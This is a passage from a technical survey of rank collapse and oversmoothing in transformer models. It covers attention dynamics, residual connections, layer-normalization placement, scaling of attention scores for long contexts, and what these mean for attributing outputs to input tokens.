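Dong and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens each from Wikipedia biographies. At each layer, they divided the distance from collapse by the size of the whole representation matrix. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, whether or not they were trained. MLPs did not seem to slow the collapse. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a trained MLP without residual connections receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and they expect retraining to slow the collapse.

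A smaller experiment avoids this problem. It used a single layer trained to predict the next positions of two points moving along opposite arcs of a circle, and repeatedly fed the layer's predictions back into it, which is equivalent to running a deep network with identical layers. Without residual connections or an MLP, the two points drifted together when the hidden vectors had 32 entries. With 128 entries the convergence was hardly visible, which fits the theorem because the larger layer also had a larger $\beta$. Adding either residual connections or an MLP greatly slowed or stopped the collapse.

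With residual connections, a path can also skip layers. To find out which paths matter, the researchers trained small transformers on three tasks, then kept only a random sample of paths of the same length. In one task, the network had to memorize random yes-or-no labels for the tokens of 500 sentences. It had six layers with two heads each, which gives 729 paths, of which only 12 pass through exactly one head. Single-head paths alone labelled over 80% of tokens correctly, while long paths did little better than guessing. Single-head paths also reached about 60% in sorting letters and 65% in finding the outer points of a set, though the gap between them and long paths was smaller in the last task.

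If large models work the same way, much of their output comes from tokens that attention has mixed only once, which would make attribution easier. But the experiment tests each group of paths in isolation, so a long path that mainly corrects the others would look useless.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat depth as continuous time. Normalization keeps every token at length one, so the tokens are points on a sphere, and each moves towards the attention-weighted average of all of them:

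$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \Pi_i\!\left(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

Here $\Pi_i$ keeps only the part of the movement along the surface of the sphere, and $b$ multiplies all the scores. Every step adds a small change to the existing vector, so this model has a residual connection, unlike the model of Dong and colleagues. It is otherwise simpler than a real transformer. It has one head and no MLP, and in the basic version the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix in every layer.

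In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the value of $b$. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, randomly placed tokens converge exponentially fast, even with arbitrary query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. This is because so few random tokens almost surely all lie in one hemisphere. Each token is then pulled towards an average of the group, so the outermost token can't move further out.

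The approach can still be very slow when $b$ is large, because each token then attends mostly to itself. For 32 tokens that start at right angles to each other, the formula gives an initial speed about 240 times lower for $b = 9$ than for $b = 1$.

When $b$ is large, tokens also form temporary clusters before they all merge. Tokens that start close together attend to each other and merge quickly, and the resulting groups hardly affect one another. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group stays near its starting place for a time that grows exponentially with $b$. For narrow groups at right angles, raising $b$ from 4 to 8 lengthens the guaranteed time roughly 55-fold. In the paper's simulation of five tokens on a circle with $b = 4$, two groups had formed by time 9 and lasted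 until about time 356, after which all the tokens merged.

One layer of an ordinary transformer corresponds to a time step of one, so a 24-layer network with these weights would stop long before the tokens merge into a single point. The clusters may therefore be more relevant to real models than the final merger. The theorem applies only when the tokens start in separated groups. Many tokens spread at random around a circle rarely do, although simulations show lasting clusters in that case too. The proof of what happens after the first groups leave their places also covers only specially prepared arrangements.

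A later paper, *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), finds lasting clusters when each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) studies the case of infinitely many tokens, where results for finite numbers do not automatically hold. Rigollet's *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) reviews the field and shows that the choice of normalization changes how fast tokens merge.

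Where the tokens end up also depends on the value matrix. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies tokens without normalization and rescales them afterwards to keep them from growing without limit. With the identity as value matrix, the tokens typically gather at the corners of a many-sided solid with far fewer corners than there are tokens. If the value matrix has a single, positive leading eigenvalue and the queries and keys meet a further condition, the tokens gather on at most three parallel planes. Tokens on the same plane can still differ in every direction along it. With the negative of the identity, all the tokens shrink to zero. The paper does not prove a general rule for the changing matrices of a real network.

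### Collapse caused by long inputs

Collapse can come from long inputs as well as from depth. Softmax attention weights sum to one, so they get smaller as the input gets longer, and a single layer can come close to plain averaging. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) analysed this effect in *Mind the Gap* for a layer with random weights and input vectors of length one at right angles to each other. With $T$ tokens, each attention weight is $1/T$ plus a random deviation. The $1/T$ part sends the same average to every position, and the deviations mostly cancel in the sum.

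They express this through singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value of the attention matrix approaches 1, while the second largest shrinks like $2\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma$ depends on the size of the query and key weights. For $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 tokens, the second largest is about 0.02.

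Nait Saada and colleagues call the result rank collapse in width. They measure it by the stable rank of the table of dot products between outputs, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank tends to 1 as the input grows. This result is weaker than showing that all outputs become identical. Suppose each of 1,000 outputs is the sum of a shared vector and an individual vector, where all these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The stable rank is 1.001, yet any two outputs are 60 degrees apart.

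Something similar happens in their first layer. The average of many perpendicular vectors is very short, so the individual part of each output is not small in comparison. A second layer then averages the individual parts together, which shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$ relative to the shared part. The tokens are almost identical only after this second layer. To prevent this, the researchers subtract $1/T$ from every attention weight, which removes the shared direction. The stable rank then grows in proportion to $T$.

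The theorems of Nait Saada and colleagues describe networks before training. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, object that trained attention scores are not independent random numbers. They replace the table of scores with a diagonal one that has the same singular values. A token with diagonal score $s$ then gives itself the weight $e^s/(e^s + \ell - 1)$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, this weight is 13% for a score of 5 and 89% for a score of 9. It passes 50% when the score is near the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, here 6.9. If $k$ scores lie well above this threshold and the rest well below, $k$ directions survive and the others merge into one shared average. In causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, more directions survive, and their effective number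 grows with the logarithm of the length.

The diagonal form is a strong assumption, because softmax acts on individual scores. Li and Yao found that the directions in GPT-2 and an image model looked randomly rotated. With random directions, a single singular value of 9 would be spread over a million scores of around 0.009 each, and attention would be almost even. Their result is better evidence for the role of the logarithm than for how many directions survive in a trained model.

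### Scaling the scores with length

The logarithm suggests making the scores larger for longer inputs as a remedy. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) multiplied them by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This significantly improved translation when a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens was tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

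Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, explain why this can work. They assume that any two normalized tokens have the same cosine similarity $\rho$ and that the query, key and value matrices are the identity. If $\rho = 0.5$ and all the scores are multiplied by 8 at every length, each token's weight on itself is 86% among 10 tokens, 36% among 100, 5% among 1,000 and 0.05% among 100,000. Increasing the length alone therefore changes the layer from mostly preserving its tokens to averaging them.

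If the multiplier is $\gamma \log n$ instead, the outcome for very long inputs depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 in this example. If $\gamma$ is below this threshold, the cosine similarity goes to 1 in a single layer without residual connections. If $\gamma$ is above it, each token attends only to itself. At the threshold, each token puts half its attention weight on itself, and the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When similarities vary between tokens, there can also be an intermediate range where each token attends to a small group of the tokens most similar to it. Chen and colleagues note that the Qwen language models scale their scores by $\log n$, while YaRN, a method for adapting models to longer texts, uses $(\log n)^2$.

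Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rules. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one, which explains why proposals range from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. In the model of *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), the factor is $n^{2/(d-1)}$ for vectors with $d$ entries. For 100,000 tokens and $d = 65$, that is only 1.4, compared with 11.5 for $\log n$. So one can't tell from a model's context length whether its attention will flatten without also knowing how its scores are distributed.

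### The same explanation everywhere, but not an even one

If the tokens collapse for a text and for every slightly altered version of it, all positions get the same attributions, as in the three-token example with equal rows, so no position provides evidence that the others don't. If the tokens form clusters instead, the attributions are the same within each cluster but can differ between clusters.

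In that example the attention weights were fixed. When they depend on the tokens, the shared explanation can stay uneven even as attention evens out. Take two tokens with the values 10.1 and 9.9, again with weights that leave everything unchanged. Both tokens give the first a weight of about 88%. Their outputs are both about 10.08, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.0008. In the next layer, attention is almost even, at 50.2% to 49.8%, but it averages two nearly identical mixtures, so the combined weights on the original tokens are still 88% and 12%. Anyone who looked only at the second layer's attention map would conclude that both tokens matter equally.

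The full Jacobian is even more lopsided, because the inputs also affect the attention weights. A small change in the first token moves both outputs of the first layer by about 1.1 times that change, while a small change in the second moves them by about −0.09 times that change. This kind of concentration can also persist. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that when tokens have a single entry, the weights are positive and there is no normalization, at most three tokens, called leaders, eventually receive all the attention of the others, with at most one exception.

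Long inputs tend to spread influence across many tokens. Below the threshold of Chen and colleagues, the average squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian, without the residual connection, goes to zero as the input grows. The output can still depend on the input. In a plain average of $n$ tokens, for example, the average squared singular value is $1/n$, yet moving all the tokens by the same amount moves the output by that amount. With 100,000 tokens, removing any one of them would have almost no effect, but removing a long passage could change the output considerably.

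## What residual connections and normalization change in theory

The collapse theorem of Dong and colleagues covers attention without residual connections, but current transformers all use both residual connections and normalization. Both change whether tokens become alike and how much an output depends on each input.

### The path that skips every layer

Residual connections let paths skip layers, so a network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ paths that go through exactly $k$ heads. With twelve layers of twelve heads, one path skips every layer and returns the original embeddings, 144 go through a single head and 9,504 go through two. Dong and colleagues suspect that the short paths prevent collapse, since a path mixes the tokens once for each head it goes through.

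They proved a much weaker result, that for infinitely many choices of weights, the tokens end up at least as far from collapse as they started, however deep the network is. Their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing and the network returns its input. They left a tight lower bound for networks with residual connections as an open problem.

The guarantee also concerns the absolute distance from collapse. Long paths turn into a vector that all positions share, and this vector can be large. Suppose two tokens have the values 1.5 and 0.5, attention is always split evenly between them, and the weights leave values unchanged. Each layer adds the average of the two tokens to both of them, so the average doubles and the difference stays at 1. After ten layers the tokens are 1,024.5 and 1,023.5, and the difference is only 0.1% of their size. Each output draws 50.05% of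 its influence from its own token and 49.95% from the other.

### Scaling the additions down

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that random starting weights have the same effect. They multiply each attention step's output by a constant $\alpha$ before adding it to the residual stream. They leave out normalization, use linear MLPs, and assume that each token attends equally to all tokens. They show that this assumption almost surely holds before training if the query and key vectors have very many dimensions.

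Even attention adds the same vector at every position. The differences between tokens therefore pass through unchanged, while the squared length of the average token grows by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ per layer on average. The MLPs stretch both parts equally on average. For $n$ tokens that start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other, the formulas of Noci and colleagues reduce to

$$\rho_L = \frac{g-1}{g-1+n}, \qquad g = (1+\alpha^2)^L$$

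where $\rho_L$ is the correlation between two tokens after $L$ layers, a version of cosine similarity that averages over the random weights. With 128 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the correlation is 0.33 after six layers, 0.97 after twelve and 0.99999 after 24. Any other fixed value of $\alpha$ except zero also leads to 1 eventually. If $\alpha$ is instead $1/\sqrt{L}$, then $g$ never exceeds 2.72 and the correlation stays below 0.014 at any depth.

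Under the same assumptions, with twelve layers, 128 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, a position's own token accounts for about 1.7% of the influence on that position, and every other token for about 0.8%. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{12}$, the token's own share is 44%. Scaling the additions down therefore keeps the tokens distinct and each position traceable to its own input.

Noci and colleagues note that gradients with respect to the input do not vanish even under complete collapse. Once all tokens are equal, small changes in the attention weights no longer affect the output, and an attention step's Jacobian reduces to a plain average that gives every token the weight $1/n$. A gradient method would still return scores after collapse, but that step would contribute equally to all of them.

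*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) confirms that a factor of one over the square root of the depth prevents collapse. It also finds that dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, keeps the correlation below 1. Dropout is less helpful for attribution, because the random differences it creates carry no information about the input. Many leading models use neither remedy at full strength after training. Dropout is normally off when a model is in use, and Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, lists several model families that add each layer's result without scaling it down.

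### Which part grows fastest

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, argue that oversmoothing is not inevitable with residual connections, because whether it happens depends on the weights. They also found that earlier papers had used "oversmoothing" to mean three different things.

The strictest definition is input convergence, in which the tokens' deviations from their average go to zero relative to the size of that average. The tokens then become identical relative to their size, which is rank collapse in the strict sense. Angle convergence requires only that the average cosine similarity goes to 1, so tokens may keep different lengths as long as they point the same way. Dovonon and colleagues use "rank collapse" for a still looser condition, that the effective rank of the token matrix goes to 1. To compute the effective rank,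 they divide the singular values by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and raise $e$ to that power. It is 2 for two equal singular values and 1.38 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Two tokens $v$ and $-v$ have collapsed by this last definition but not by the other two.

Their model has the same attention matrix $A$ and the same weights $W$ in every layer, and no MLP or normalization:

$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + A X_{\ell-1} W$$

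They write $H$ for the transpose of $W$, which has the same eigenvalues. Suppose the tokens are all multiples of one vector, where the vector is an eigenvector of $H$ and the multiples form an eigenvector of $A$. A layer then multiplies the whole matrix by

$$1 + \lambda(H)\,\lambda(A)$$

where $\lambda(H)$ and $\lambda(A)$ are the two eigenvalues. If $A$ and $H$ have enough eigenvectors, any input is a sum of such pieces. With every layer, the piece with the largest factor, ignoring signs, gains on the others, and in the end it dominates.

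As with plain averaging on a graph, the eigenvalue of $A$ with the largest absolute value is 1, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every token. Dovonon and colleagues prove that the dominant piece always involves either this eigenvalue or the lowest eigenvalue of $A$. If all eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, the eigenvalue 1 dominates and the tokens converge. If all eigenvalues of $H$ lie between −1 and 0, the lowest eigenvalue of $A$ dominates and the tokens stay different. Without a residual connection, the factor is $\lambda(H)\lambda(A)$, so the eigenvalue 1 always dominates.

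Suppose each of two tokens gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The eigenvalues of $A$ are then 1, for the average of the tokens, and 0.2, for their difference. With $\lambda(H) = 0.5$, each layer multiplies the average by 1.5 and the difference by 1.1, so over $L$ layers the ratio of the difference to the average shrinks by a factor of $(1.5/1.1)^L$. With $\lambda(H) = -0.5$, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.9, and the ratio grows by a factor of $(0.9/0.5)^L$.

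| After ten layers | $\lambda(H) = 0.5$ | $\lambda(H) = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the relative difference | 0.045 times | 357 times |
| Tokens that started at 1.1 and 0.9 | 57.9 and 57.4 | 0.036 and −0.034 |
| Influence of a position's own token | 52% | 50.1% |
| Influence of the other token | 48% | 49.9%, with a negative sign |

In the second column, the tokens end up almost opposite.

The second case can still end in rank one. With longer vectors, $H$ has several eigenvalues, and usually one pairing of an eigenvalue of $H$ with an eigenvalue of $A$ has the largest factor. In the limit, every token is then a multiple of the same vector, but the multiples differ and some are negative, so the tokens are not all equal and do not all point in the same direction. The rank can stay above one only if several pairings tie for the largest factor. In Dong and colleagues' example with zero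 value weights, all the pairings tie because every factor is 1.

The influence figures in the table show why unlike tokens don't guarantee distinct explanations. With $\lambda(H) = -0.5$, the first output is roughly 0.17 times the difference between the first and second inputs, and the second output is the negative of the first. A method that ignores signs would give both outputs the same nearly even attribution, just as it would after collapse. More generally, when one combination of inputs dominates, the influence profiles of all positions are proportional to each other, even if the positions look nothing alike.

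The result can be reconciled with that of Noci and colleagues. Uniform attention has one eigenvalue of 1, and the rest are 0. Nait Saada and colleagues found that random attention approaches this state as the input gets longer. The residual connection then leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, and only their average changes. In a random network, each layer has new weights, which on balance lengthen the average. Training could in principle find weights that shrink it instead.

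The theorem's proof assumes that all eigenvalues of $A$ are real, which is false if, for example, three tokens each attend mostly to the next one in a circle. Complex eigenvalues can change which pattern dominates, but tokens still converge for positive $\lambda(H)$ and fail to converge for $\lambda(H)$ between −1 and 0. The theorem also requires every attention weight to be positive, while a model that generates text gives later tokens a weight of zero. It describes the limit of infinitely many identical layers but doesn't give the rate at which tokens approach it.

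Dovonon and colleagues then measured all three kinds of smoothing in trained models, with their MLPs and normalization in place. In four image models trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the tokens became more alike with depth by all three measures, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the twelve-layer models. In a small image model trained on CIFAR100, a dataset of tiny pictures, the tokens became less alike by all three measures. In a version of BERT that took at most a day to train on one graphics card, the tokens alternated between becoming more and less alike.

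To test the role of $H$, they trained new models in which its eigenvalues had to stay either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. On CIFAR100, the negative range reduced smoothing by every measure and the positive range increased it, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, the choice of range hardly affected the first two measures and had some effect on the effective rank in later layers. In the language model, the effects were partial. One likely reason is normalization, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If these weights are negative and normalization comes before attention, they reverse the effect of $H$.

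### The dispute over layer normalization

In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) pointed out a mistake in Dong and colleagues' argument that layer normalization "plays no role" in preventing collapse. Layer normalization rescales each token by its own amount. Dong and colleagues described it as multiplying the token matrix from the right, which would let them merge it into the next weight matrix, but multiplying from the right rescales each feature by the same amount for all tokens.

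They first extended the collapse theorem to attention masks, the rules for which tokens a position may attend to. Without residual connections, normalization or MLPs, tokens still collapse exponentially if at least one token can reach all the others, directly or over several layers. If it needs $r$ layers to do so, and every permitted attention weight is at least $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed factor per layer is

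$$(1-\varepsilon^r)^{1/r}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.9 when $r = 1$ and 0.995 when $r = 2$. In text-generating models $r$ is 1, because every position can attend to the first token. If positions can attend only to their immediate neighbours, $r$ is large and the bound guarantees almost nothing. These are only upper limits, but tests on BERT with everything except attention removed also showed slower collapse for narrower masks. A narrow mask also restricts attribution directly, because after five layers of attending to immediate neighbours, an output can depend only on its own token and the five on either side.

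Wu and colleagues then added normalization that only rescales vectors. If the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens that start out linearly independent still collapse exponentially. Other value matrices can prevent this. In their two-token counterexample, the first token attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both. The value matrix turns a vector $(a, b)$ into $(a, wa+b)$, where $w$ is a constant above 1, and normalization then rescales the result to length one.

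With $w = 2$ and a positive first entry, the first token settles at $(0, 1)$. For a range of starting points, the second settles at about $(-0.5, -0.87)$, 150 degrees away. Averaging it with $(0, 1)$ gives $(-0.25, 0.07)$, the value matrix turns this into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, and rescaling returns it to $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so it stays there. The value matrix reverses the first token's effect on the second token's direction, and normalization restores the length that averaging removed.

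The example refutes the claim that normalization plays no role, but does little to help attribution. Once the tokens have settled, each layer shrinks a small change in the second token to 13% of its size. A small change in the first token also fades, roughly with the inverse square of the depth. The two outputs remain far apart and have full rank, but they hardly depend on the exact inputs. Batch normalization had the same effect on the three-node path.

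Wu and colleagues also proved that suitable weights give resting states of every possible rank. They report that few starting points led to any particular resting state in simulations. In their experiments on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, normalization alone stopped rank collapse in a randomly initialized BERT without residual connections or MLPs. In the trained BERT, normalization and the other components together prevented collapse. The complete trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT mostly kept full rank in all layers, but their token representations became concentrated in a narrow range of directions.

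*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) offers a third answer, a theorem that layer normalization leaves the tokens' affine rank exactly unchanged under a few mild conditions. Affine rank is 1 if all tokens lie on a line and 2 if they lie on a plane.

A counterexample shows that this is wrong. The tokens $(1, -1, 0)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, 1, -2)$ lie on a line and meet all the conditions. Each token's entries already have a mean of zero, so normalization only rescales the tokens to the same length. They stay in the same plane, so they now lie on a circle around the origin. No line meets a circle in three points, so the affine rank has gone from 1 to 2. Under these conditions, normalization does preserve ordinary matrix rank, which Cirrincione also considers, if it adds no constant vector afterwards. In this example, the matrix rank is 2 before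 and after.

Even a correct theorem about exact rank would not settle the dispute, because two tokens that differ in the tenth decimal place can still have rank two. In Wu and colleagues' example, the attention and value matrices are both invertible, so the rank is exactly two after any finite number of layers, with or without normalization, but normalization changes what the tokens approach as layers are added. Normalization also affects measures of near-collapse in trained models. In all 13 models that Dovonon and colleagues tested, normalization steps raised the effective rank. In one standard image model, they raised it by about 10, while attention and the MLPs each lowered it by about 10.

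Cirrincione makes a similar argument for residual connections. According to another of his theorems, attention with a residual connection raises the rank for almost every input that lacks full rank. "Almost every" here means all except a set of zero volume, but the inputs without full rank already have zero volume among all inputs, so the theorem would hold even if the rank rose for none of them. The rank certainly doesn't rise when all the tokens are identical, because every average of them is the same vector, so every position adds the same result and the tokens stay identical. Residual connections can therefore not undo a complete collapse, although they can keep tokens from collapsing in the first place.

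### Pre-norm and post-norm

The position of the normalization step also matters. The original transformer and BERT use post-norm, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition. GPT and Llama use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that goes into attention or the MLP. If $f$ is the attention step or the MLP, the two are

$$\text{post-norm: } h_\ell = \text{Norm}\big(h_{\ell-1} + f(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f\big(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

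Here $\ell$ counts these blocks, of which a transformer layer has two.

Everett explains the difference by comparing the Jacobian of a block's addition with that of the residual connection around it. In post-norm, every block starts from a stream of the same length, so the ratio of the two Jacobians is constant. In pre-norm, each block receives an input of standard length and adds a result of about the same size, while the stream itself gets longer. With random starting weights, the additions are nearly at right angles to the stream, so its length grows like $\sqrt{\ell}$ and the ratio falls like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The hundredth block therefore has about a fifth of the relative weight of the fourth.

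In a simplified case, pre-norm preserves much more of the original embedding than post-norm does. Suppose the embedding and every addition have length one and are all at right angles. After twelve pre-norm blocks, the stream has length $\sqrt{13}$, so the embedding and each addition are each 28% of its length. In post-norm, each rescaling divides everything already in the stream by $\sqrt{2}$. After twelve blocks, the embedding is down to 1.6% of the stream's length, while the latest addition is 71%. After 48 blocks, the embedding is 14% of the length in pre-norm and 0.000006% in post-norm. The embedding's total influence can be greater than these figures, because the additions also depend on it. Trained weights will change the figures too, so mixing ratios need to be measured.

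Everett's own experiments measure a different kind of rank, the effective rank of the Jacobian between the first and last layers at a single position. They use networks of MLPs without attention, so tokens never mix. If this rank is low, only changes to the embedding along a few directions affect the output, and a gradient method can miss the rest of what the embedding contains. In untrained post-norm networks, the effective rank fell towards zero with depth, while in pre-norm networks it levelled off. Each normalization removes one direction from the Jacobian, but this accounted for a loss of at most 0.4% of the full rank. Nearly all of the loss came from the constant weight of the blocks.

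The drawback of pre-norm is that its deep layers are less effective. When the blocks' outputs are small compared with the residual stream, most of the Jacobian comes from paths through only a few blocks. The network then acts more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one, which again makes attribution easier.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, studied how the placement of normalization affects similarity between tokens. They extended the model of tokens as particles on a sphere by following only each token's direction, since a final normalization discards its length. In this model, a token's length slows its change of direction, because an addition of a given size can turn a longer vector less.

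The original sphere model corresponds to post-norm, and with identity weight matrices its tokens almost always merge. The same holds in pre-norm if there are fewer than $e^b$ tokens, where $b$ again multiplies the attention scores, but the tokens merge much more slowly. For tokens that start at right angles, the gap between their cosine similarity and 1 eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ in post-norm but only like $1/t^2$ in pre-norm, where $t$ counts layers. At these rates, between layers 10 and 20 the gap would fall to a quarter of its size in pre-norm and to about two billionths in post-norm. Peri-LN, a newer scheme that also normalizes each block's output before adding it, eventually closes the gap at the same slow rate as pre-norm but moves tokens further in the early layers.

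The pre-norm rate depends on identity weights, which make the additions line up, so the stream's length grows in proportion to depth. If the length grows only like the square root of depth, as with random weights, the same equations make the gap shrink like $e^{-4\sqrt{t}}$, and the gap at layer 20 is about 0.5% of the gap at layer 10. Either way, pre-norm slows the convergence without changing where the tokens end up. The model has no MLPs, which could also change the endpoint. Noci and colleagues also saw slower alignment with pre-norm in their simulations of random networks, but the placement of the normalization made little difference once they scaled the additions by $1/\sqrt{L}$.

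In a trained pre-norm model, the growth of the residual stream weakens the effect of later additions much more for some tokens than for others. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) tracked a language model that gained blocks during training. The typical size of an entry in the residual stream rose from 7.1 to 11.5 for regular tokens, but from 119 to 425 for tokens that mark document boundaries. Relative to the residual stream, an addition of a given size is therefore 37 times smaller at a boundary token than at a regular one, so the boundary token's representation hardly changes once it has become large. With post-norm, the typical entry size stayed below 2.5 for both kinds of token. A single measure of how much a layer mixes tokens can miss such differences between them.

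### Separating the heads

Cirrincione also raises a problem unrelated to token similarity. A layer sums the outputs of its heads, and he claims that no later step can recover a single head's contribution from that sum. If this were true of the whole model, it might seem to rule out tracing an output back through particular heads.

Whether we can recover the terms of a sum depends on their directions. Suppose head 1 can write only multiples of $(1, 0)$ and head 2 only multiples of $(1, 1)$. If the sum is $(5, 2)$, head 2 must have written $(2, 2)$ and head 1 must have written $(3, 0)$. If both heads can write only multiples of $(1, 0)$, a sum of $(5, 0)$ could be $(3, 0) + (2, 0)$ or $(4, 0) + (1, 0)$, so we can't tell from the sum what each head wrote.

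The standard version of BERT resembles the first case. Its 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, 768 in total, and the sum also has 768 entries. For almost all weights, the sum therefore determines every head's result, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate it by inverting a matrix. Cirrincione concedes that the combined map is generally invertible. The claim then holds only in a narrower sense, that one can't tell from the sum which head contributed what without knowing the weights.

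The residual stream poses a harder problem. After twelve layers, a stream of 768 numbers holds the sum of the embedding, twelve attention results and twelve MLP results, and the final vector alone does not determine these terms. Attribution methods can also use the weights and record every head's result before the model adds it up. With the attention weights held fixed, they can divide each head's result exactly among the positions it drew on, but this division still has to continue through the earlier layers down to the embeddings.

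## Whether networks collapse in training and after it

With residual connections, whether tokens become alike depends on the weights, so we can't determine from theory alone what happens in trained networks. Two groups of researchers made networks collapse during training in 2026, and others looked for signs of collapse in networks that had trained successfully.

### Weakening the residual connection

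Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, trained small pre-norm language models with 12 or 24 layers and about ten million parameters. Each block multiplied the residual stream by a factor $\alpha$ before adding its own result:

$$h_\ell = \alpha\,h_{\ell-1} + f\big(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

The researchers kept $\alpha$ at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps and then lowered it to 0.02 by step 3,000. The networks collapsed only near the end of this decline. When the researchers stopped lowering $\alpha$ at 0.03, every 12-layer network kept its rank, but some 24-layer networks lost it.

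The test for collapse was the stable rank of the last layer's tokens after their average was subtracted. This rank was about 8 in healthy networks and below 1.5 in collapsed ones. A value of 1 means only that the tokens lie on a line, so they could still differ in useful ways. The training loss suggests that they didn't. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It was 7.55 to 7.63 in the collapsed networks, and a model that used only how common each token is would score 7.64. The loss of healthy networks was about 1.8 lower, which means they gave the correct token about six times the probability.

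Attention had also become almost evenly spread across tokens. The entropy of the attention weights was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks, on a scale from 0 (a position attends to a single token) to 1 (it attends equally to all tokens).

Across ten runs and a replication with ten more, 18 networks collapsed and stayed collapsed, while the other two recovered by themselves almost at once. Untreated copies of the 18 were still collapsed after another 4,000 steps. Hofmann and Mäder then tried to repair copies by adding terms to the loss that reward a higher rank or less similar tokens. They tried five versions on each network, and all 90 attempts failed. Another 32 attempts, some at ten times the strength, also failed.

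Even at its basic strength, the strongest type of term had a gradient about 9% as large as the ordinary loss's, so it was not too weak. But that gradient hardly reached the later layers, where the collapse was completed. The ordinary loss couldn't help either, because attention weights make no difference once all tokens are alike. In 17 of the 18 networks, its gradient with respect to the query and key weights was below 0.000001 in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived the same effect for untrained networks.

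Only restoring the residual connection reversed the collapse. All 18 networks regained their rank when the researchers gradually raised $\alpha$ back to 1. Setting it to 1 at once increased the query and key gradients at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. In the main study, two of eight networks recovered when $\alpha$ was raised only to 0.1, seven at 0.3 and all eight at 0.6, although every network had still been healthy at 0.1 when $\alpha$ was being lowered. The loss of the recovered networks stayed 0.21 to 0.56 above that of healthy ones, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

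A lasting collapse was hard to produce with the residual connection intact. Much stronger weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) and much larger starting weights caused no lasting collapse in 24 runs. Multiplying the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by 16 for 200 steps lowered the rank, but all eight networks regained it without intervention. These networks were tiny, so the result may not hold for large ones.

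The collapsed networks are an extreme case for attribution. A model that predicts little more than word frequencies makes almost no use of the text, so there is hardly anything to attribute. But a method that scales its scores to add up to 100% would still return a full set of percentages. The experiment can't show how influence is distributed in a healthy network, because it tracks gradients with respect to the weights, not the input tokens.

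### Collapse in post-norm training

A network can also collapse with its residual connections at full strength if it uses post-norm. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer language models with 180 million parameters. At a peak learning rate of 0.0006, the model trained stably for all 40,000 steps, but at 0.0008 it collapsed around step 2,644. Three runs with higher learning rates also collapsed, and their loss then stayed close to what word frequencies alone would give. They proved that a network can't do much better than this once its tokens are nearly identical, because it has to make almost the same prediction at every position.

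They explain the collapse in two stages. The first takes place before training. They measure token similarity as

$$t = \frac{n\,\lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

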